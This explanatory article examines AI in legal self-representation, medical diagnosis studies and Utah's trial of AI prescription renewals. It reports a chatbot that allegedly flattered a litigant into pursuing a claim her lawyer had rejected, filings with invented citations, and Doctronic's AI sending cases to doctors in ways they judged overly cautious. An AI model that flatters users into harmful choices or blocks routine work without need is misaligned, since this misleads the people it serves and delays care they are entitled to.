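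The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, instead challenged the advertising of DoNotPay, a company that had promoted a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, so no court examined the allegation. The commission's final order, in 2025, required the company to pay money and notify past subscribers, and barred it from claiming without evidence that the service performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay can still sell the service. This approach poses little risk to a company like OpenAI, which tells everyone its chatbot is not a lawyer, and it doesn't help an opponent like Nippon, which never bought anything.

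### How many people do this, and how they fare

Federal court records suggest that many other people are using AI to represent themselves, as Dela Torre did. *Pro Se Automation*, by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, found that the share of civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11% to 16.8%. The study covers more than 4.5 million cases since 2005, and the share had been steady until 2022, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026 through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged almost none from before ChatGPT and more than 18% of those from 2026.

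*Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) also examined federal complaints, and Kalish reports that both studies flagged over 18%. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which appears to be another version of Cohen-Sasson's study, gives 13.9%. That is a net share, calibrated against complaints written before these tools existed, and it covers the whole period since their release, so it should be lower than a figure for 2026 alone. The flagged complaints cited more authorities than the others and were more likely to come from people suing for the first time.

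The 18% is a rough estimate. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that Shah and Levy sampled 200 complaints from each year, so 18% is about 36 complaints from 2026. Given sampling error alone, the true share could be between about 13% and 23%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls detection software a suspect method, and Shah and Levy used Pangram, one of two detectors that Stanford HAI found either missed AI text in court filings or needed extensive tuning. But Pangram flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT, so it is unlikely to be raising many false alarms now. If it misses AI text, the true share is higher than 18%.

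It is unclear whether AI caused the rise in lawsuits, because people who would have sued anyway may have started using it to write their filings. Georgetown Law objects that Shah and Levy ignored older causes such as the state of the economy. MLex notes that the increase is most obvious in simple kinds of case, such as consumer credit and foreclosure, and weaker in complex ones such as patents. This supports Shah and Levy, since AI drafting would plausibly produce that pattern, but a weak economy might also produce it by causing more disputes over debts and homes.

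The burden on the courts is clearer. Shah and Levy found that in 2025, cases brought without a lawyer generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. Some of the increase comes from the larger number of cases, but they also describe the cases as "heavier", with more motions in each. The cases are not finishing any faster.

Cohen-Sasson found no evidence so far that better drafting has improved win rates, and the flagged complaints were more likely than others to be dismissed and to end early. This doesn't prove that AI help weakens a case. People whose claims several lawyers have turned down may be especially likely to try a chatbot, and their claims would then fail with or without it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to offer AI help to a random half of a group of litigants and compare the outcomes, which neither study did.

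### Whether a chatbot is better than no lawyer

Americans have no general right to a lawyer in civil cases. The Legal Services Corporation is a nonprofit that supports civil legal aid for people on low incomes. Bayles writes that in 2022 it reported receiving 1.9 million requests for help a year and turning down half of them for lack of resources. David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Bayles that policymakers should take account of a "less than perfect" tool if the alternative is no help at all. But Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts said that access to bad legal help "isn't really access to justice".

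Dela Torre's case is a poor example for Engstrom's side, because she had a lawyer. He had told her something true and unwelcome, and ChatGPT allegedly persuaded her not to believe it. Angela Tripp, who works on technology at the Legal Services Corporation, told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that". A lawyer who encourages a hopeless claim risks losing their reputation and licence. A chatbot trained to please its users may encourage one, and then draft the papers at almost no cost. Looking up every citation would expose invented cases, but it would not fix this fault. OpenAI has replaced its models since January 2025, and a newer one might well have given her the same answer as her lawyer.

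Bad advice can also leave the user worse off than no advice. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a man who sued over the rights to single-character web addresses and routinely filed fake citations, even after apologising for AI errors. The judge dismissed the case and ordered him to pay $66,000 of the other side's legal fees. Opponents also bear costs, such as the $300,000 Nippon claimed. A fair comparison between using a chatbot and having no lawyer has to include those costs.

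What a client tells a lawyer when seeking advice is normally confidential, but in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude were not protected, partly because Claude was not his lawyer. Judges in Michigan and Colorado have ruled the other way for people representing themselves, treating the chatbot's output as the litigants' own preparation for the case. Until higher courts settle the question, the other side may be able to obtain what a litigant tells a chatbot about the weak points of a claim and use it as evidence.

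Nearly all these examples are of people who chose to sue. The research has the same focus, since Shah and Levy and Cohen-Sasson both examined complaints. Engstrom's argument is strongest for people who are sued, usually in a state court, such as a tenant facing eviction or a borrower sued by a bank. If they file nothing, the court can enter a default judgment, and the plaintiff wins without a contest. A chatbot that helped a tenant file a plain answer on time could make a real difference, even if its legal arguments were mediocre. We can learn almost nothing about that from the win rates of federal plaintiffs.

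AI can also help more people get legal help without replacing the lawyer. Tripp described a clinic in Tennessee where volunteer lawyers help people clear their criminal records. Paperwork that once took an hour now takes minutes with AI, and the lawyers spend the time saved talking to their clients.

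## AI and doctors compared on diagnosis

Medicine allows a cleaner comparison than court records do, because researchers can give the same case to a doctor and an LLM and check both answers against the known diagnosis. In two prominent comparisons published in 2026, the AI did better than the doctors. But both used written cases or records, so they measured only part of a doctor's work, and neither established whether having a doctor supervise such a system makes it safer.

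### Microsoft's simulated consultations

AI systems now correctly answer almost all the multiple-choice questions that researchers long used to compare them with doctors. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's health AI unit, thinks those questions have little to do with medical practice. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). In October 2026, *Science* published his team's study of MAI-DxO, a program that guides an LLM through a diagnosis one step at a time.

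The team's test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most of which the journal chose because they are hard. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* how an earlier version turned each published case into a simulated consultation. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or AI can then ask about her history and physical examination, order specific tests, or name a diagnosis, which ends the case.

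A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file. It releases a finding only when asked for it specifically, and it does not interpret results. Both doctors and models often asked for tests that the published case didn't mention. At first the gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, but that hinted that the tests were irrelevant, so the researchers had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

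A third model graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. A 4 meant the answer might miss a detail but would leave treatment largely unchanged. Microsoft's own doctors regraded 112 answers and disagreed with the model's grade on five, usually because they thought it was too strict. The researchers also calculated the cost of each work-up, counting $300 per visit plus the price of each test ordered, taken from an American health system's price list.

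MAI-DxO has a single LLM play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the others' work for consistency. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, commits to a diagnosis.

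For the *Science* study, Microsoft added a second set of more typical emergency department cases. The table combines the main results from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* with Сизов's (2026) breakdown by model in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*.

| Who made the diagnosis | Hard journal cases | Typical emergency cases |
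|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, main result | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors | 36% with references, 22% without | 47% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79% | little different from GPT-5 with MAI-DxO |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.5 with MAI-DxO | almost 87% | about 85% |

The doctors were generalists who worked alone. In the 2025 version, Microsoft tested 21 American and British doctors with a median of 12 years' experience. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that Microsoft barred them from consulting search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. They solved 20% of the cases, and Microsoft announced that its system was four times as accurate. Letting doctors use textbooks and the internet, as they would at work, reduced the ratio to 2.3. That gap is still far too large to be due to chance over 304 cases.

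Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying LLM. GPT-5 scored 79% on the hard cases with only a short prompt, and MAI-DxO added about four points. Weaker models gained more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46% to almost 69%. Microsoft's researchers say that gains shrink as a model approaches the maximum score. On the typical emergency cases, neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.5 became noticeably more accurate with the simulated panel, so for ordinary work the comparison is effectively between doctors and a general-purpose chatbot with a good prompt.

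The panel does more to control costs. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model alone cost an average of $7,850 per case, against $2,963 for the doctors. With MAI-DxO, it reached slightly higher accuracy for $2,397. In the newer study, GPT-5 alone cost about $8,400 per hard case, and MAI-DxO cut that by about $3,000. A version tuned to save money scored 81% at less than half the cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. A model that orders every possible test looks accurate in a simulation, but a real hospital would have to pay for those tests and the patient would have to undergo them.

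OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5, so these scores probably understate what is now possible. But a newer model isn't always better at a given task. GPT-5.5 came out months after GPT-5 and, without the panel, was seven points less accurate on the hard cases. A hospital that switched to it, assuming it was better, could have lost that accuracy without noticing.

### What the simulation leaves out

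A patient as puzzling as those in the journal would see a specialist or a team, and Microsoft tested neither. The comparison shows that the system beats generalists on cases they would normally refer to someone else. That is useful where no specialist is available, but it is weaker evidence that the system could replace the specialist.

The gatekeeper is also easier to question than a real patient. It answers in clinical language, without forgetfulness or embarrassment, whereas a real patient may mention the important symptom last or describe chest pain as indigestion. When a doctor in the simulation asks about the abdomen, the gatekeeper reports a finding that another doctor already obtained by examining the patient and deciding what mattered. The simulation therefore tests whether the AI or doctor knows what to look for, but not whether they could find it. The invented test results are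 probably too tidy as well, because the gatekeeper makes them fit the case, and real results sometimes don't.

The patients in the hard cases are all ill, but much of general practice consists of recognising people who need no treatment, and a system that is good at finding rare diseases can do badly at that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one patient in 1,000 has a certain serious disease, and that a system detects it in 90% of those who have it but also suspects it in 5% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, it would send about 50 healthy people for further tests, and fewer than one in 50 of the people it suspected would have the disease. A high score on hard cases is therefore weak evidence of how a system would do in general practice. The emergency cases partly answer this objection, and there the AI's lead over the doctors was smaller, though still 33 points.

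The simulation also ends at the diagnosis, so it doesn't measure the quality of treatment or whether patients recover. Emergency doctors often send patients home without a firm diagnosis after ruling out anything dangerous. This can be good care, but it earns no credit on a test scored only on the final diagnosis.

Memorisation is less of a worry because GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 on the hard cases when each worked alone. If remembered answers explained the scores, GPT-5.5 should have done better, since the journal had published all 304 cases by the time OpenAI released it in April 2026 and it may have seen the answers in training. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, many of which were published after the models' training data ended.

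### Real records and real patients

In a study that *Science* published in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, gave an OpenAI model information from the charts of 76 real emergency department patients. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage, when staff first decide how urgent a case is, and admission to the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and the doctors in 55%.

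The study had 76 patients, so the 12-point gap amounts to about nine people and its true size is uncertain. The model was o1-preview, according to M3 Global Research, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times. A current model would probably do better on the same charts. But to produce those charts, a nurse or doctor had already spoken to the patient, taken measurements and written down what seemed relevant. The study therefore supports using AI for a second opinion on a record more directly than it supports replacing the people who wrote it.

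*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) describes a test of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, in a working primary care clinic. AMIE took the medical histories of 98 patients while doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

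None of the 98 conversations had a safety stop, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or one in 33. A busy clinic could see that many patients in a day or two. The corrections also matter, because nobody would have made them in an unattended system. Taking a history is only the start of a consultation, and *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) points out that doctors still wrote better treatment plans than AMIE did.

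Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same Boston hospital. Patients who agree will talk to the system while also receiving the usual care from staff, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors', according to Сизов. King expects it to be the largest study of its kind. Because the AI's advice won't affect treatment, the design protects patients but can't show how they would fare if it did. The study can show how often the AI and the doctors disagree and, if researchers follow the patients for long enough, who was right.

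### When patients consult the model themselves

In the studies so far, professionals wrote the case, chose the prompt or watched the conversation. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health don't have that help. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how much this help matters. They gave members of the public in Britain short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine it was their own. The participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used an LLM, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

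The models usually named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the same descriptions directly, but people who used those models did no better than the control group. In the transcripts, users left out important symptoms, and the models mentioned the right condition among several wrong ones, so users didn't know which to believe. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

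Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, and found that these simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fare. The same objection applies to Microsoft's method, in which a gatekeeper model answers every question fully.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or be too frightened to. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are also old. Current models may ask more follow-up questions, which would address one of the main causes of failure. But higher scores on written cases wouldn't show that a newer model had fixed the problem, because the models in the trial already did well on them. An AI doctor meant to work unattended needs to be tested with untrained users.

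### AI support in Kenyan clinics

The most encouraging evidence from ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported on a tool that read the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant the clinician should stop and look at a possible serious error, but the clinician still made every decision. Independent doctors reviewed records from visits with and without the tool and found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors where clinicians had it.

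Clinicians at first ignored many of the tool's warnings, and the benefit appeared only after Penda had adjusted the tool and coached its staff to use it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. Still, the study involved real patients with ordinary complaints, so it is better evidence about routine care than tests on puzzles from a medical journal.

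The Penda study showed better decisions but not better health. It found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, which is not surprising because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does.

Trials large enough to show a difference in serious harm are expensive. Suppose that one visit in 1,000 ends in serious harm and that AI support would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need

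n ≈ 7.84 × (0.001 + 0.0005) / (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000

patients in each group. A trial of a few hundred patients can find out whether they liked the chatbot, and perhaps whether its diagnoses were right, but it can say almost nothing about rare disasters.

### Errors graded by harm

Experts could help with this difficulty by rating how much harm each error would do. Microsoft's grading scale partly covers this. A score of 1 means that acting on the diagnosis would probably lead to harmful care, while a 3 means that the doctor or AI found the right kind of disease but made a major error about its cause or location. Both count as wrong in the published accuracy. MAI-DxO's accuracy was 83%, so it got about 52 of the 304 hard cases wrong, and a patient would want to know how many of those scored a 1.

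NOHARM, a benchmark released in 2025, mainly measures harm. It uses real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. For each case, experts listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug, and rated how much good or harm would come from taking or omitting each one. A model therefore loses marks for leaving out an urgent test as well as for recommending a dangerous drug.

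The models made severe errors in a substantial minority of cases, and most of these were omissions. Omissions are the errors a supervisor is most likely to miss, because a doctor reading a sensible plan has to think independently to notice what it leaves out. The best models still did better on safety than the generalist doctors who took the same test. The experts were judging written plans, so nobody knows how many of these errors would have reached a patient. Developers have since released stronger models.

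Diaz (2026) reports in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that Google's health agent, which answers questions about a person's own health data, did better than plain Gemini but left safety gaps in 17% of its summaries. That percentage alone doesn't show how serious the gaps were. Missing heart attacks at that rate would be intolerable, whereas omitting reminders to see a doctor would be a nuisance.

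### Keeping a doctor in charge

Experiments show that a doctor and an AI together don't always do better than either alone. The usual proposal for addressing these worries, having a doctor approve whatever the AI recommends, assumes that they will. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 on difficult written cases scored hardly better than doctors who used their usual references. GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups, and the doctors who could consult it often didn't use the better answer available to them.

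AI help does sometimes improve doctors' diagnoses. In an earlier experiment with AMIE, clinicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each of a set of difficult cases. Their lists included the right diagnosis in 36% of cases when they worked unaided, 44% with a search engine and 52% with AMIE. AMIE alone did better than the clinicians did with its help.

A little algebra shows why supervision can lower accuracy. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right. The supervising doctor corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers by overruling them. The accuracy of the pair is then

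a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than the AI's own accuracy a only if

c / s > a / (1 − a)

If an AI is right 83% of the time, a doctor who reviews its answers must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one to avoid lowering the overall accuracy. A doctor who corrects a third of the errors but overrules a tenth of the correct answers lowers the accuracy to about 80%. The required ratio rises with the AI's accuracy, reaching 19 for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

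This formula treats all errors alike, but the case for supervision is strongest when some errors are much worse than others. The earlier comparison of harms used invented severities of 10 units for an everyday error and 1,000 for a grave one. With those figures, the doctor just described would spoil about eight correct answers in 100 cases, adding about 80 units of harm if the resulting errors were everyday ones. If the doctor also prevented a single grave error, that would avoid 1,000 units, and the pair would be less accurate than the AI but much safer. Trials that report only accuracy don't show whether real doctors catch the grave errors.

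Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, is a reason to doubt that doctors would reliably catch an LLM's errors. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested two groups of doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI critically. Both groups could consult an LLM's advice on written cases, but the researchers had planted errors in some of the advice for one group. That group's diagnoses were clearly less accurate, even though the doctors were free to ignore the advice. Because the researchers chose how many errors to plant, the trial does not measure how often a real system would give wrong advice.

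Relying on AI may also weaken the skills doctors need to supervise it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. The AI was an image-recognition system that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, not a language model. Looking only at examinations done without it, the researchers found that experienced endoscopists detected growths in a smaller share of patients after the centres adopted AI than before. This was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the cause was lost skill, doctors might become less able to catch the AI's mistakes the longer they use it.

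None of this shows that patients would be safer without the doctor. In the trials where AI alone did best, it received a clear written case, and in practice somebody has to examine the patient and write one. The doctor may also be there to answer for the result, whether or not they improve its accuracy. But the trials do undermine the assumption that a doctor's approval makes a system safe. A hospital could test this by slipping cases with known answers into the queue, some with a wrong recommendation attached, and counting how many errors its doctors catch and how many correct answers they overturn.

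## Utah's trials of AI that prescribes

Utah is testing whether an AI system can safely prescribe without a doctor approving each prescription. In its oldest prescribing trial, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Doctors approve every renewal at first, and the plan is to phase out this approval if the results are good. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes Doctronic's system as based on an LLM. In a newer trial, Nolla Health's system goes further and issues first prescriptions for acne.

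Both trials run inside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme under which a government suspends certain rules for a limited, monitored trial. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants submit a short proposal and then one of 20 to 50 pages, which outside clinical and technical experts review. Office staff then try the product and look for ways to make it fail. To suspend a rule, the office also needs the signature of the agency that enforces it. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which disciplines doctors. An agreement lasts up to 12 months unless the office extends it, and the office can end it at any time.

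### A renewal from request to pharmacy

Doctronic and Utah signed their agreement in October 2025. The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

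The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed even though it is titled a draft, sets out the steps a patient follows. The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the label and checks the name. Doctronic then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

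Next, the AI interviews the patient. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that an AI generated the renewal and can send it back to a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or remotely. Each renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

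The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes that the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, because the list included three drugs for which the memorandum proposes checking blood results. Under the proposal, Doctronic should have recent results on file before renewing apixaban or rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, or soon after it first renews chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

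### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

The contract has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI's renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. In the third phase, doctors review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Other accounts differ from the contract. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. Dinsmore describes 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug, followed by random checks on about 10%. Both versions omit the phase in which doctors review every renewal after it is issued. In an April 2026 letter to its medical board, the state said, as the contract does, that a clinician would review second-phase renewals soon after issue, though the office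 can amend the contract's safety plan in writing.

Utah has already changed how medications advance through the trial. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group now advances separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group, and still needs the office's approval to enter the second phase. This is an improvement. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, the original review of 250 prescriptions across all medications would have included about five for blood thinners, and the AI could have started renewing them unattended based on its record with drugs such as cholesterol pills.

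The contract requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. The later agreement for Legion Health's trial, which covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, does set one. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors and the AI to agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second. The AI must also hand the case to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania.

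Reviewing a renewal after the pharmacy has it is less dangerous than it would be for a drug given in an emergency. Most of these patients have taken the drug for months, and a doctor who spots a problem the next day can telephone them while they still have 89 tablets left. That protection mostly disappears in the third phase. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and the system handles 10,000, so that ten are wrong. If doctors check a random 10%, the chance that they see none of the ten is

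0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

and if they check 5%, it is about 60%. Sampling of this kind would quickly expose a fault that affects one case in 20. For rarer faults the state would depend on patients, pharmacists and the AI's own referrals.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Under the contract, the licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, which would otherwise count as unlawful conduct. It makes a similar promise to doctors who served only as the named prescriber, relied on the AI and never dealt directly with the patient. For these doctors, it also sets aside the rules on unprofessional conduct.

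This is hard to reconcile with what the office tells the public. The office says in its FAQ that each AI prescription is issued under a human doctor's licence, so that every order has an accountable practitioner, and that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. The standards still exist, but the agency that enforces them has agreed not to enforce them for this activity.

The agreement binds only the licensing division, so an injured patient keeps every right to sue. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the office or the division that arise from its work. The contract's main terms do not mention malpractice insurance, but Doctronic says it has bought a policy that explicitly covers its AI (Medical Economics, 2026). The office now says that every company in the sandbox must either carry such insurance or be able to pay claims itself.

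However, when the office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service for its May memorandum, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 unless a patient bought more than 50 renewals in six months. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause, and removing the denial and the cap for AI renewals. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed updated terms among the office's improvements to the trial. A court might have refused to enforce the old terms, but a patient who read them could easily have concluded that suing was pointless.

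### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all of which fell within the first phase. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

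The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new tests. Doctors judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious. The table converts the percentages to numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
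| AI referred the case, doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the case, doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% is less informative than the 91%. The second doctor looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. On the other hand, the second doctors sided with the AI in about two thirds of the cases they reviewed. The state's slides to the medical board describe doctors as agreeing with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is the right comparison, and the office now expects companies to publish it, but agreement is a crude measure when doctors differ this much among themselves.

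Neither figure would meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, although the two companies may count agreement differently, and asking for a blood test is not the same as finding an error. Before the trial, Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone in which its treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases. The state had publicly quoted a figure of more than 99%, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). But urgent care mostly concerns new and short-lived complaints, while the trial renews drugs for long-term illness. The drop to 91% illustrates why a system needs testing on the job it will do.

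The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. They also based their decisions on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask a patient on a blood thinner about black stools, the doctor would probably not have known that anything was missing. Automation bias may have raised the agreement rate further. The agreement rate also doesn't measure patients' health, since two doctors and an AI can all approve a drug that is slowly damaging a patient's kidneys.

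There is even less evidence on harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that, after about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Doctronic itself used a published scale to rate the cases in which doctors and the AI disagreed, and found that the risk ranged from none to minor-to-moderate. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users.

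How much a clean record proves depends on the number of cases, which appears in neither Fierce Healthcare's nor TechTarget's account of the results. It was probably small. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and the original contract allowed the second phase to begin after 250 patients, yet the trial was still in the first phase seven months after the launch. If there were 250 cases and no serious harm in any of them, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as

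3/250 = 1.2%

or about one patient in 83. Showing that serious harm happens in fewer than one renewal in 10,000 would take some 30,000 renewals without any.

A doctor approved every prescription in this phase, so even a much longer clean record would provide little evidence about the AI acting alone. It would show that the AI and the doctor are safe together. The state also counts only reported incidents, and a patient who has a stroke two months after a renewal may never connect it with the website.

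Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that it knows which referrals were overly cautious. This could spare some patients a delay, since 87 of 1,000 had one that a doctor thought unnecessary. But the adjusted system would differ from the one the doctors reviewed, and it will approve some requests that the original was right to refer. The state said that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

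The office has started an independent review of the data. Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one in its seventh month, with a doctor approving every prescription renewal. The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026, and the office writes that it must approve any continuation.

### What the AI can't see

A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected a drug, but not whether their kidneys have since deteriorated, their blood pressure is now too low, or a hospital stopped the drug last week. That information would be in the patient's medical record, which Doctronic did not have to consult. Critics wanted the state to require it to do so.

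In its May memorandum, the office considered three options. The first would require Doctronic to obtain either the full record or a free video appointment with a doctor before any renewal. The second would require it to offer both and write down the reason if the patient declined. The third would leave the trial unchanged. The office recommended the second. It cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the first option would exclude many of the people the service might help most.

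Its main argument was that ordinary practice is no better. A doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of renewal requests with little time for each. Utah pharmacists can already supply up to 30 days of a regular medicine, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. If patients would otherwise get this kind of care, holding the AI to a higher standard could leave them worse off.

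The memorandum acknowledges where the comparison fails. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while the AI has only typed answers. Missing records also matter most in long-term illness, because the important question is usually what has changed since the last visit. The office replies that the drug list leaves out the medicines for which records matter most, but the office's own proposals for blood thinners suggest that the list included some of them.

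Who uses the service also matters, because a patient who gets a $4 renewal may otherwise have gone without medicine, or may have seen a good doctor who would have made a better-informed decision. The office acknowledges that it doesn't know how the service's users differ from other patients.

The possible benefit is large. The memorandum cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, which he said includes cost. Faster renewals don't help people who stop because of side effects or forgetfulness, and only a controlled comparison could show how many of the others they help. The office wrote in its three-month report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

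Michelle Mello of Stanford also warned that AI renewals could lead patients to miss useful visits, in a commentary summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in, and may then check other things, such as whether a cancer screening is overdue. Doctronic limits consecutive renewals, so some of these visits still happen, but less often. Mello also objected that there was no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's results. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation and published the results, at least in summary.

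### The licensing board's objection

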